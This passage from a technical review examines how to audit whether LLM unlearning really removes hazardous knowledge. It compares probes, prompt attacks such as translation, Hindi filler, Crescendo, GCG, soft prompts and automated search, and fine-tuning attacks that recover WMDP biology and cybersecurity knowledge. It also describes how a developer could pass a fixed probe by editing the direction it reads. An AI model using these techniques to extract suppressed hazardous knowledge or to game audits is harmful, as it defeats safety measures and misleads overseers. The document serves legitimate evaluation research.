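*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model's output can hide information that its activations still contain. Suppose the last activations shift along some direction *v* depending on the sensitive answer, and let *W* be the matrix that maps them to logits. If *Wv* adds the same amount to every logit, the shift cancels out when the model turns logits into probabilities. Let ε measure how far *Wv* is from such a uniform shift, and let μ be the average position along *v* for each answer. Under some assumptions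 about noise, the information about the answer in the next token is at most ε² times the variance of μ, while the lower bound on the information in the activations does not depend on ε. When ε is zero, the output reveals nothing about the answer, but the last activations still contain it. A logit lens would also miss it, because it uses the same *W*, but a fitted linear probe could read the shift along *v* directly.

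Reisizadeh and colleagues then train a copy of *W* at each layer, in effect a trained logit lens. They fit it on part of the forget set and use it to generate free-form answers to the rest. In one example, a Llama-2 model unlearned with NPO gives the wrong year for a celebrity's party, while the probe at layer 28 gives the right one. They also report severe leakage from RMU, which holds up well against linear probes. However, their probe is large. In a Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights, *W* has about 131 million entries, compared with about 16,000 for a four-way linear probe. A probe that large could have learned a good deal from its own training set.

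### How large a probe may be

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the standard check, the control task with random tags that Voita and Titov later used. It defines a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. On ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and, through memorisation, 21.6 points on the control.

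Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units lowered the control score to 80.6% and left the real score at 97.2%. Using fewer training examples and penalizing large weights could also help. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably improve selectivity. Neither did stopping training early.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still presents control tasks as the answer to this problem, but they need adapting for removed knowledge. Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe can beat chance on the control only for words that occur in both the training and the test set. If each removed fact occurs in just one of the two, a probe of any size will score at chance on random answers, so the control can't detect the problem. An auditor would have to attach the random labels to something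 that recurs, such as the pathogen a question is about.

Control scores depend on the representation as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang found that moving from ELMo's first layer to its second lowered a linear probe's accuracy from 97.2% to 96.6% but raised its selectivity from 26.0 to 31.4, perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

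For unlearning, a never-trained baseline is therefore the better way to check whether a probe is too large. A larger probe is acceptable if it scores poorly when fitted to a model that never saw the subject. If it scores well there, it has learned the subject from its training questions or found a shortcut, such as choosing the longest option. Linear probes need this check too. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025), which studies refused rather than removed knowledge, notes that a probe's simplicity makes this kind of learning less likely but does not rule it out.

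### What probes have found in unlearned models

An early test used "Who's Harry Potter", a version of Llama-2 that its developers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter novels. By their own measure, it showed 77% less familiarity with the books. For *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,239 trivia questions with GPT-4's help, each with a right and a wrong answer, and fitted a linear probe at the last token of every layer. When the wrong answers were easy to rule out, the probes were as accurate on the unlearned model as on the original. More plausible wrong answers produced a noticeable but fairly small gap in accuracy.

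This is good evidence that the unlearning was shallow, but weaker evidence that probes find what other tests miss, because the unlearned model also answered the trivia questions about as well as the original when asked directly. The probes scored higher than the original model's answers, which could mean that the model contained more knowledge than its answers showed, or that the probes had learned to recognize the kind of answer GPT-4 tends to write as the right one. Lynch and colleagues compared the probes with the models' answers but not with a never-trained model, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

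The most systematic evidence comes from Goel and colleagues, who unlearned facts about invented authors (the TOFU benchmark) and news and Harry Potter text (the MUSE benchmark) from Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Linear probes could still identify which texts belonged to the forget set after every unlearning method the team tried. The team's residual score, which counts only information that the original and unlearned models share at the final layer, ranked the methods in the same order on all three models.

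| Residual information on TOFU, in bits | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the loss on the forget set | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Gradient difference | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| NPO | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| SimNPO, a simpler variant of NPO | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| RMU | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Retraining without the data | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The gap between every method and retraining is convincing, but the exact values are less so. Goel and colleagues also report how much information each method removed. By their equations, removed and residual information should add up to what the original model held, so the sum should be the same for every method. On Llama, the sums range from 0.63 bits for raising the loss to 0.89 for RMU. That 0.26-bit spread is larger than most of the differences between neighbouring methods, so an auditor shouldn't rely much on the second decimal place.

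They also tested whether the residual score predicts attacks. One attack fine-tuned the unlearned models on a few harmless examples, and the other removed a direction from their activations. The score's correlation with the success of fine-tuning was 0.60 on Llama, 0.65 on Gemma and 0.71 on Qwen, and with the success of removing a direction 0.45, 0.56 and 0.51. A standard test for whether a model has seen a text did worse in all six cases, with values from 0.24 to 0.51. (The paper calls these figures correlations in one place and regression coefficients in another, so the direction of the relationship is more certain than its strength.)

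Rupa and Andy found that probes can detect memorised text even after large changes in a model's behaviour. Four unlearning methods, including NPO and RMU, changed Pythia-70M's output by up to 62 nats (a unit of log-probability) without removing the trace their probe detects. All these studies measured lost knowledge or memorised text, not lost refusals. They are also all limited because a probe can only find what the model computes while reading the question.

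### Knowledge that never reaches the activations

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) argue that linear probes are too weak to detect information that remains in the weights. For example, probes on RMU models do not reach high accuracy, yet people have jailbroken these models. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the removed facts, accuracy on the held-out facts returned to at least 88% of the original model's.

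Probes can miss knowledge that fine-tuning recovers because RMU scrambles the activations that later layers depend on. Suppose a model normally works out which virus a question is about by layer 7, and layer 15 then supplies a fact about that virus. After RMU, layer 7 produces much the same meaningless vector for every question about viruses. Layer 15 still has the weights to produce the fact, but it no longer gets the input it needs. A probe can't find the fact before layer 7 because the model hasn't retrieved it yet, or after layer 7 because the activations are noise. An attacker who fine-tunes the model only has to repair the few scrambled layers for the rest to work as before.

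The activations are a function of the question and the weights, so they can't contain more information about the answer than the question and weights do together, but they can contain much less. A low probe score limits the V-information in the activations for the auditor's own prompts, but not in the weights or in the activations that a more effective prompt would produce.

An attacker may not need to change the model's weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* cites a test by Łucki and colleagues in which removing certain directions from an unlearned model's activations raised its score on WMDP's biology questions to 64.7%, about the same as the original model's score. A certificate should therefore state whether its attacker may only read activations or may also edit them, because editing may recover all the removed knowledge even when reading recovers none.

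A linear probe can also miss knowledge that no one has tried to hide. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports that when the training text presents facts about a person in only one wording and order, a model can memorise the text without encoding those facts linearly in its activations at the person's name. Such a model is also very hard to get correct answers from, even after fine-tuning. It might pass both a probe test and a fine-tuning test for unlearning and still recite the original passage when given its opening words.

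If a regulator fixed the probe in advance, a developer who knew the choice could pass by editing the direction that the probe reads, leaving the knowledge in place. Rupa and Andy removed the direction that their probe reads from one layer of Pythia-70M. The memorisation gap at that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model could still recite the passages almost as well, with a loss of at most 0.116 nats per token.

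### Probing and fine-tuning the same model

Probes and fine-tuning sometimes lead to the same result, and the "Who's Harry Potter" model would have failed both tests. Lynch and colleagues also fine-tuned it on 8,000 sentences from the first three books, after which its familiarity with the series came close to the original model's.

The results for RMU are harder to reconcile. Goel and colleagues give it the lowest residual score, and *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025), which tested eight methods with outputs, logits and probes, also judged it robust. But *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that methods like NPO generally resist fine-tuning on the removed subject better than methods that disrupt representations, such as RMU. The order was reversed for fine-tuning on unrelated data. This may explain the correlations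 that Goel and colleagues found, since their fine-tuning attack used harmless examples. A probe score may therefore be a fair guide to how well a model resists fine-tuning on unrelated data, but misleading if the attacker has a few virology papers.

Training a model to withstand probes seems to help partly against fine-tuning. Reisizadeh and colleagues propose an unlearning method that trains against probes at several layers at once. After a relearning attack on news articles, their model scored 61% lower on verbatim recall than one unlearned with a method designed to resist relearning. It scored only 19% lower on questions about the content, a measure that matters more for hazardous knowledge.

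The clearest side-by-side comparison of fine-tuning and probing is in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025). The paper studied Evo 2, a model with 7 billion weights trained on DNA sequences instead of text. Evo 2's developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, so the study tested data filtering, not unlearning. The task was to rank mutations in human viruses by their measured effects. Evo 2's own output had a correlation of 0.034 with the measurements. Fine-tuning on viral sequences for 2,000 steps, which took 28.9 hours on a high-end GPU, raised this to 0.164. A linear probe on the original model, without fine-tuning, reached 0.159 on a slightly smaller test set.

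A developer who looked only at the output would have concluded that the filtering had worked. But the probe was trained on 5,600 mutations with known effects, while the fine-tuning used sequences without such labels, so the two attacks differed in data as well as method. As a control, Wei and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to a Llama text model not trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2's correlation was 52.8% higher, which puts Llama's at about 0.10. Roughly two thirds of the probe's score was therefore available without a biological model. The rest probably comes from general knowledge of genomes that carries over to viruses, since Evo 2 had not been trained on the viruses themselves. All these correlations are low, and Wei and colleagues do not consider the model's abilities readily exploitable.

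### Which attackers a probe represents

A model fails a probe test when the probe recovers held-out facts clearly better from its activations than from those of a never-trained baseline. A failure is enough to reject a claim that the knowledge is gone, and anyone with the weights can extract at least as much as the auditor did. It does not show that someone who can only prompt the model could do the same, because the model may never turn that part of its activations into words.

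A pass shows only that, up to sampling error, no linear probe can extract more than a stated amount of information from the tested layers and token positions with the auditor's prompts. It provides little evidence about larger probes, fine-tuning, edited activations or other prompts, and almost no evidence of removal for methods that scramble activations, such as RMU.

Few real attackers match this family. Anyone who can read a language model's activations usually has the weights and can also fine-tune them. An attacker who wants instructions has little use for a probe that picks one of four letters. A probe is a realistic attack when the attacker wants a prediction, as with Evo 2, where it performed about as well as the fine-tuning and used far less compute. It also represents the customer of a service that returns internal vectors or logits but keeps the weights private. *Large Language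 Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* fits its probe to output logits, which such a customer could do too. For an open-weight language model, a probe is best used as a first screen that takes little compute and rejects bad removals before anyone runs a stronger attack.

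## Testing with prompts and in-context examples

A probe test covers only the auditor's own prompts. A prompt attacker searches for other prompts that draw out the knowledge, without changing the model's weights, and often needs only chat access.

### What the attacker controls

The attacker chooses the wording and language of a question. They can put worked examples before it or paste in retrieved text, such as a textbook page. They also decide how many turns a conversation lasts and how often to ask. An ordinary user of a closed service can do all of this within the provider's limits.

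An attacker who has the model's weights can also optimise the prompt. *Greedy coordinate gradient* (GCG) uses the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output, to pick a string of tokens that makes the answer the attacker wants more likely. The string is often nonsense, but it is still text, so an attacker can find one on an open model and try it on a closed service. A *soft prompt* consists of vectors that the attacker adjusts freely and that need not match any real token. Nobody can type a soft prompt into a chat window, so soft-prompt attacks belong only in a certificate that covers people who run the model themselves.

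### Rephrased questions and worked examples

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested simple prompts on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B after unlearning with RMU or LLMU. LLMU raises the loss on the forget set while keeping outputs on other text close to the original model's. They either put five answered questions from another subject before each test question or rewrote the question, for example by translating it, turning it into a poem or removing technical terms. In the most extreme cases, both on Llama with LLMU, accuracy rose more than tenfold. Translating the questions into Farsi raised accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity section from 1.0% to 17.8%, and translating them into Hindi raised accuracy on its biology section from 3.0% to 37.4%.

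These multiples make the attacks look stronger than they were. A score of 1% is far below chance, which means the model mostly didn't answer. Doshi and Stickland also report accuracy on only the questions the model answered, and this fell under both translations, from 51.4% to 46.8% in cybersecurity and from 59.4% to 48.6% in biology. Dividing overall accuracy by this figure gives the share of questions answered, which in biology rose from about 5% before the translation to about 77% after it. The prompt mainly got the model to answer, and the model's accuracy on the questions it answered was barely above the 46% it would get by always picking the longest option. Doshi and Stickland had also selected unlearned models that scored below 20%, which favours models that don't answer.

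Better evidence comes from a broader attempt to make models unlearn all of biology using Wikipedia articles. Adding five chemistry questions with answers to the prompt raised the score of Llama with LLMU on general biology from 11.7% to 39.6%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered also rose, from 57.2% to 64.3%, not far below the original model's 69.6%. The chemistry examples are unlikely to have taught it that much biology.

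*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* separates knowledge from formatting by scoring both the written answer and the logits of the four answer letters. In its clearest result, putting irrelevant Hindi text before each WMDP biology question raised the accuracy of a Zephyr model unlearned with ELM (erasure of language memory) from about 30% to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. The filler contained no biology, and even without it the model answered about 90% of the questions in the right format, so the knowledge must have been in the weights. The filler also raised the accuracy of linear probes, so a probe test using only the original wording would have missed this knowledge.

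The other seven methods resisted the prompts. RMU and two others showed little change under any of them and kept most of their general ability. The remaining four, including gradient difference, did worse on general questions, so some of their apparent robustness may be due to a general loss of ability.

### Conversations and automated searches

Tests from 2026 use stronger attackers. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) ran several attacks on five unlearning methods and reported the highest score any attack reached. One attack, Crescendo, starts with a harmless conversation and escalates by referring back to the model's replies. With help from GPT-5.2, Diamant and colleagues also wrote 100 questions on harmless biology close to the removed material.

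| Llama-3-8B, biology | Direct question | Strongest prompt attack | Harmless neighbouring questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 69.1% | – | 100% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 26% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 48% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 36% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 38% |

RMU and SimNPO score about the same on the direct question but differ by 32 points under the attacks. RMU made Llama resistant, but it also left the model doing little better than guessing on harmless biology. The Zephyr results are more favourable to RMU. That model kept nearly all of its general knowledge and 47% accuracy on the neighbouring questions, and the strongest attack still reached only 36.4%.

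For one model, Zephyr with SimNPO, the strongest attack scored 41.4%, lower than the 45.6% from asking the question directly. A real attacker would simply ask, so every set of attacks should include the direct question. The maximum in the table is taken over conversations as well as GCG, which needs the weights, so it doesn't measure how much a user of a closed service could recover.

*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for prompts that recover unlearned answers. One language model writes variations of a question, the unlearned model answers them, and the answers are scored to select which variations the first model develops further. The search can try up to 4,220 prompts per question. On TOFU's questions about invented authors, it recovered 60% of the answers from a model unlearned with SimNPO that had revealed 2% when asked directly. Repeated sampling without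 refining the prompt recovered 18.5% after 10 attempts and 45.25% after 1,000. A certificate that covers prompting therefore means little unless it states the number of queries.

On 100 WMDP biology questions, the same search reached 93% on a model trained to say that it didn't know, 60% on an NPO model and 33% on a SimNPO model. SimNPO therefore looked stronger than NPO on WMDP, although it had looked weaker on TOFU, where the search reached 36.25% on the NPO model.

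*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) used a similar search with eight styles of prompt on models unlearned with NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, a variant that also rewards plausible false answers. The average success rate was between 72.8% and 84.3%, compared with 87.5% for an unprotected model, which would mean that unlearning had achieved almost nothing. However, the test covered only 40 questions about two authors, and it counted an attack as successful if a judge model scored the answer above 0.2 out of 1 for leakage. When a person checked ten of the responses, two that the judge had counted as leaks were false answers. One of the paper's examples of recovered knowledge is that the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model could guess from the name.

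### When the answer comes from the prompt

The information in a correct answer may have come from the model, the prompt or both. Diamant and colleagues dropped one automated attack, PAIR, because the prompts it generated often contained clues or parts of the answer.

The same problem affects REBEL, which gives the true answer to the model that writes the prompts. Rybak and colleagues tell that model not to reveal the answer, but their printed examples show that it sometimes does. For a question about where an author grew up and how this influenced her writing, the search produced prompts that mention her childhood in Karachi, the place given in the answer. For a question about another author's genre, the successful prompt asks which universe his work enchants. The model being tested answered Star Wars, which is correct but also an obvious guess.

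The search can also succeed through luck. On the multiple-choice questions, it stops as soon as any prompt makes the right letter the model's first choice. If a model knew nothing and its choice varied randomly from prompt to prompt, ten prompts would produce the right letter at least once for 94% of questions. A low score may then mean only that the model keeps choosing the same wrong letter. Free-form answers have a similar problem, because a judge that wrongly flags one response in a thousand would, if its errors were independent, flag at least one of 4,220 responses 98.5% of the time. Real attackers don't have an answer key, so they wouldn't know when to stop. Since Rybak and colleagues report no never-trained baseline, we can't tell how much of their scores comes from recovered knowledge and how much from hints and luck.

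A model can also learn from a conversation. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), a second model coaches an unlearned one over several rounds of dialogue. This design is sensible for imitating a student, but any improvement could come from the coaching.

Soft prompts are the extreme case. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, took questions from TOFU and optimised a few soft tokens for each until the model produced the known answer. On Llama-2, this took an average of 2.95 tokens for the model trained on the invented authors, between 3.06 and 3.40 for seven unlearned versions, and 3.07 for the base model, which had never been trained on those authors. An audit using this attack would therefore have rejected every unlearning method, even a perfect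 one.

Chen and colleagues then used soft prompts to produce strings of random characters that no model could have learned. One soft token was enough for 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. A soft token for Llama-2 is 4,096 numbers, which hold about 65,000 bits at 16 bits each, while 150 random characters from an alphabet of 94 take up fewer than 1,000 bits. The token has ample room for the whole string, so the model may only be decoding what the optimiser stored there.

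### Controls for the auditor

The first remedy is to use one prompt for many questions. The auditor chooses or optimises the prompt on some removed facts and measures recovery on held-out ones. If the prompt works on the held-out facts too, it can contain their answers only by accident. Hindi filler passes this test easily because it is the same kind of text for every question.

Short text prompts also have little room to store answers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each token carries at most 15 bits, so a 20-token prompt carries about 300 bits, while WMDP's biology answer key takes up to 2,546 bits. A single soft token could hold the whole key many times over, so even a universal soft prompt is evidence that the model retains the knowledge only if the auditor scores it on held-out facts.

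Held-out facts don't rule out shortcuts such as picking the longest option, so the auditor also needs a baseline model that was never trained on the material to be forgotten. *Nullify* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) runs about 11,200 prompts from six types of attack on three versions of Llama-2: one trained on all of TOFU's authors, one retrained without the authors to be forgotten (the baseline), and one that unlearned those authors through the paper's method. A response counts as a leak if it contains the exact answer.

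| Share of responses that leak the answer | Before unlearning | Retrained without the facts | Unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97.5% | 8.5% | 25.3% |
| Forced opening words | 63.3% | 8.7% | 22.2% |
| Several turns | 40.5% | 8.5% | 12.8% |
| Worked examples | 38.8% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| Fill-in and multiple choice | 28.5% | 21.0% | 3.0% |
| Average of the six attacks | 39.1% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

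The retrained model leaked 21.0% of answers to fill-in and multiple-choice questions about people it had never seen. Without this baseline, an auditor might have mistaken those correct guesses for failed removal. Zhai and colleagues report equal averages for the retrained and unlearned models, but this gives too favourable an impression. An attacker uses the best prompt available, and the plain question extracted almost three times as much from the unlearned model as from the retrained one. On worked examples, the unlearned model leaked less than a model that had never learned the facts. This suggests suppression, as one would expect, since Nullify leaves the weights unchanged and only corrects the activations while the model runs.

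For prompts written separately for each question, the auditor should repeat the whole search on the never-trained model, with the same number of attempts. Comparing the two models on only the final prompts would be unfair to the unlearned model, because the search tailored those prompts to it.

The auditor should also use questions that cannot be answered from the context. Worked examples can come from a different subject, as the chemistry questions did. Whoever writes the prompts should not know the answers. When the context must be relevant, the auditor can use the conditional method of Hewitt and colleagues, where the baseline B is the full prompt, including every turn the attacker wrote.

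### Putting the knowledge back in context

These controls treat information in the prompt as contamination. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that such information is the main problem for anyone who wants to stop a model from doing something harmful. They use the term *ununlearning* for supplying removed or never-learned knowledge in the prompt so that the model behaves as if it had that knowledge.

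Shumailov and colleagues divide knowledge into *axioms*, the basic facts, and *theorems*, which follow from them. For example, a cat is something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. If a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger, the model still needs "big" and "striped" to reason about zebras, so a user can define a tiger in one sentence and the model can reason about tigers again. Removing the axioms would prevent this, but would also ruin the model's understanding of zebras. Better unlearning doesn't help, because no unlearning method can do better than never having trained on tigers. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs. They concede that filters have limits too, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context.

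The argument is sound, but it is supported by illustrations rather than experiments, and how much it matters depends on what the attacker has to supply. An attacker who pastes in complete instructions already has the hazardous knowledge and gains only help with understanding and applying it. It is more worrying if the model can derive something dangerous from a few harmless definitions. That is plausible for conclusions that follow from ordinary chemistry or biology, but much less so for arbitrary facts, such as the measured effect of a particular mutation, which a model can't work out from first principles. Models that reason better can derive more, so removing the same facts protects less as models improve.

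If a model answers only because the prompt contains the answer, a certificate that its weights don't store the knowledge remains true. But the same answer can disprove a claim that the model cannot help with a dangerous task, even if the model was never trained on the subject. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, for example, could answer from a supplied passage. A regulator who cares about the task therefore needs to test the complete service, especially if it includes a search tool, because the model can then fetch a passage the attacker doesn't have.

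Ren and colleagues suggest that suppressing outputs may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge, whereas data protection law may require actual removal. Suppression seems enough for a closed service, because users can reach only the outputs. A provider who can show that no prompt extracts the knowledge has little need to show that the weights have lost it, but it is difficult to show this for every prompt.

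### Easy to state, hard to exhaust

This family is easy to define as any text of up to 100 tokens, with up to 1,000 queries. But with a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10^450 such texts, and small changes can have effects that are hard to predict. For example, there was little reason to expect that Hindi filler would undo ELM's unlearning but barely affect the other methods.

The form of a question can change the result even when it tests the same fact. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested removed facts through six kinds of indirect reasoning, for example by asking on which continent a person held citizenship without naming the country. On Llama-3.1-8B, NPO reduced accuracy relative to the original model by 71.9% on direct questions, but by only 26.8% on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false consequence. On a 14-billion-parameter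 Qwen model, a newer method, PALU, reduced accuracy by 80.4% on direct questions and not at all on the backward ones. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from guessing, since there are few continents to choose from and the measure doesn't include a comparison with a model never trained on the facts. Even so, the differences are too large for an auditor to assume that one form of question represents the rest.

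A fixed list of prompts defines the attacker family clearly, but it certifies resistance only to the prompts on the list. Gupta and colleagues compared how much the same 320 combinations of question and attack style leaked from each of their four unlearned models. The correlations between models ranged from −0.02 to 0.29, so the combinations that worked on one method were a poor guide to those that would work on another. A list built from past successful attacks could easily miss the weakness of a new method, and a developer who knew the list could train against it. Researchers also keep adding new kinds of prompts. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026), for instance, includes prompts that mention a forgotten subject together with one the model should remember.

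A provider can make a stronger claim about ordinary use. If the model reveals no removed facts in response to 3,000 independent prompts drawn at random from real traffic, the rate of leakage in that traffic is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't apply to a deliberate attacker, who searches for the rare prompt that works. A provider can slow that search by capping queries and watching for thousands of variations on one question.

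## Testing with short fine-tuning on limited data

An attacker who can fine-tune the model doesn't need to find a rare prompt that elicits the hazardous knowledge. In Łucki and colleagues' test, fine-tuning on five examples restored an RMU model's biology score almost to its original level. But a high score after fine-tuning may reflect knowledge the model learned from the new data rather than knowledge it had retained, and an unlearned model shouldn't fail certification for learning virology from virology papers.

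The main remedy is to train the model on some of the removed facts and score it on others. This works only if the training facts don't reveal the held-out ones.

### Retraining on T

Deeb and Roger begin with a strict definition of removal. Let θ be the weights of the trained model, U the unlearning method and Y the right answer to a question. The method has removed the answer if the mutual information between the new weights and the answer is zero:

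I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If the year had been 1949, the training text and the original weights would have been different, but after perfect removal the unlearned weights would not differ in any predictable way. The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess. General knowledge is enough to rule out a founding date a million years ago, but not to choose between 1948 and 1949.

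Nobody can rerun history to check this directly, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. The developer collects independent facts that the model knows, unlearns all of them, and splits them at random into a set T, which the attacker sees, and a set V, which the attacker doesn't. The best unlearning method is then

U* = argmin over U of max over attacks of E[Accuracy_V(Attack_T(U_{T∪V}(θ)))]

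The developer unlearns T and V together, the attacker then uses T to attack the resulting model, and the auditor measures accuracy on V, averaged over random splits. The attacker chooses the attack that maximizes this average, while the developer chooses the unlearning method that keeps it low.

Choosing an attacker family means choosing which attacks the "max over attacks" covers. No one can search every attack, so Deeb and Roger use a single one, *retraining on T*, which fine-tunes the unlearned model on T and then tests it on V. If the unlearning method suppressed both sets in the same way, training that undoes the suppression of T should also undo it for V. High accuracy on V shows that the weights still held the facts. Deeb and Roger add that accuracy near chance means the mutual information is probably low, but testing only one kind of attack is too little evidence for that conclusion.

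They use four datasets. *Years* contains questions about the dates of twentieth-century events. *MMLU* is a general exam benchmark, which they sort into ten subject groups, using four for T, one for V and five as the retain set. *WMDP-Deduped* has 785 of the 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, chosen by filtering out skill-based questions and any that resembled each other. *Random Birthdays* pairs invented names with random birth years, which the researchers first taught the model. The other three test knowledge from pretraining, the model's original training on a large body of text.

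In each run, T has 628 questions and V has 157. The developer unlearns the facts as plain sentences, while the attacker trains and scores on multiple-choice questions, so a model can't pass by forgetting only one format. The attack makes six passes through T at each of six learning rates, from 10⁻⁷ to 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. A rate that is too low leaves the suppression in place, and one that is too high damages the model, so testing a single rate could make hidden knowledge look absent. Deeb and Roger keep the best result, repeat the test with a second choice of V, and average the two results.

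Their *recovery rate* is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after the attack divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same attack. Giving the original model the same training cancels out any general practice effect.

### What the attack recovered

Using Llama 3 8B, Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. They measured lost knowledge rather than lost refusals, and chose versions that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the retain set. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method.

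The recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing, so if the original model scores 64%, a model that knows nothing and scores 25% still has a recovery rate of 39%. A recovery rate of 88% then means a score of 56.3%, which is about 80% of the way from guessing to the original model's score. The methods still clearly failed to remove the knowledge, but they achieved more than the gap between 88% and 100% suggests.

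The MMLU result is the hardest to explain as re-teaching, because the attacker trains on subjects other than the one being scored. Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining on T brought back much of the knowledge in *Years*.

On *Random Birthdays*, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. If the original model knew nearly every birthday, guessing alone would give a rate of about 25%, so the attack recovered very little. As a control, Deeb and Roger ran the attack on a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its best score was 31.2%. Because this is a maximum, luck may explain much of the excess over 25%. The control supports their assumption that knowing some birthdays doesn't help with the others.

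Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model fairly superficially, so later training can easily reverse it. If so, an unlearning method tested on freshly taught facts may only have to undo a recent, shallow change, while hazardous knowledge from pretraining is harder to reverse. A benchmark such as TOFU, which uses fine-tuning to teach the model about invented authors, may then make a method look more robust than it would be on real biology. This explanation rests on one dataset, and the results for RMU don't fit it well.

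The birthday result was also sensitive to small errors in the dataset. In an earlier version, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining on T did recover the information. When the researchers replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for the two methods. They don't explain why a few duplicates mattered so much. An auditor should check a dataset for such errors before trusting either a pass or a fail.

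### Can the attack find knowledge that is known to be there?

A test that fails to recover anything is more informative if it has already succeeded on a model with hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger built such a model by teaching it random birthdays with the second half of its layers frozen, until it answered 98% correctly. Then they froze the first half, which held the facts, and trained only the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays. They used other people's birthdays as the retain set, so the model had to hide facts person by person. Its accuracy was 35% on the hidden birthdays and 82% on the others. Retraining on T quickly raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays to 83%.

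They also tested RepNoise, a defence designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. A short search over learning rates and training lengths would have overstated the defence's strength, because after an extensive search the attack recovered about as much accuracy as fine-tuning the original model did.

Deeb and Roger say that passing the test doesn't guarantee the knowledge was removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on T might repair only the parts that hide T. Their stress test doesn't settle this, because it hid the facts individually but all in the same half of the layers.

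The procedure also requires facts that are independent of each other, and skills can't be split into independent parts. A model retrained on half of a set of programming problems will get better at the other half, whether or not it had unlearned the skill. A certificate based on retraining on T can therefore cover discrete facts about pathogens but not the ability to plan an experiment, which may matter more.

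### When the seen facts teach the unseen ones

Fine-tuning questions are often assumed to be independent of the test questions, but this is hard to achieve. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, tested this on TOFU by writing ten multiple-choice questions about each of its 200 invented authors. They used Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, so it could not have known anything about these authors. Yet training it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions significantly raised its accuracy on the rest.

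The questions must therefore share patterns that help a model pick the right option without knowing the author. An auditor who ran the same attack on an unlearned model could mistake the resulting accuracy for recovered knowledge. The control on *Random Birthdays* doesn't rule out this problem for WMDP-Deduped, where the longest option may be a useful clue. Each dataset needs its own baseline from a model never trained on the facts. The problem is smaller for *Years*, where the four options are dates of the same length, and the attack recovered those facts too.

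Feng and colleagues propose an *injection budget*, a limit on how much information an attack may put into the model. The answers to 628 four-choice questions carry up to 1,256 bits, while the answers to 157 held-out questions need only 314. Counting bits would therefore not rule out that retraining on T re-teaches the held-out answers, so the test has to rely on the facts being independent.

The result also depends on how the auditor scores the answers. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned Zephyr models and scored them on WMDP biology questions in two ways. Accuracy tended to return to the original model's level when they compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but not when they compared the probabilities of the answers' full text, particularly for NPO. Their models also needed fewer examples to relearn when the attack used the same format as the unlearning. Retraining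 on T uses multiple choice for both training and scoring, so a certificate that relies on it should also report a score for written answers.

### Smaller attacks, unrelated data and counting steps

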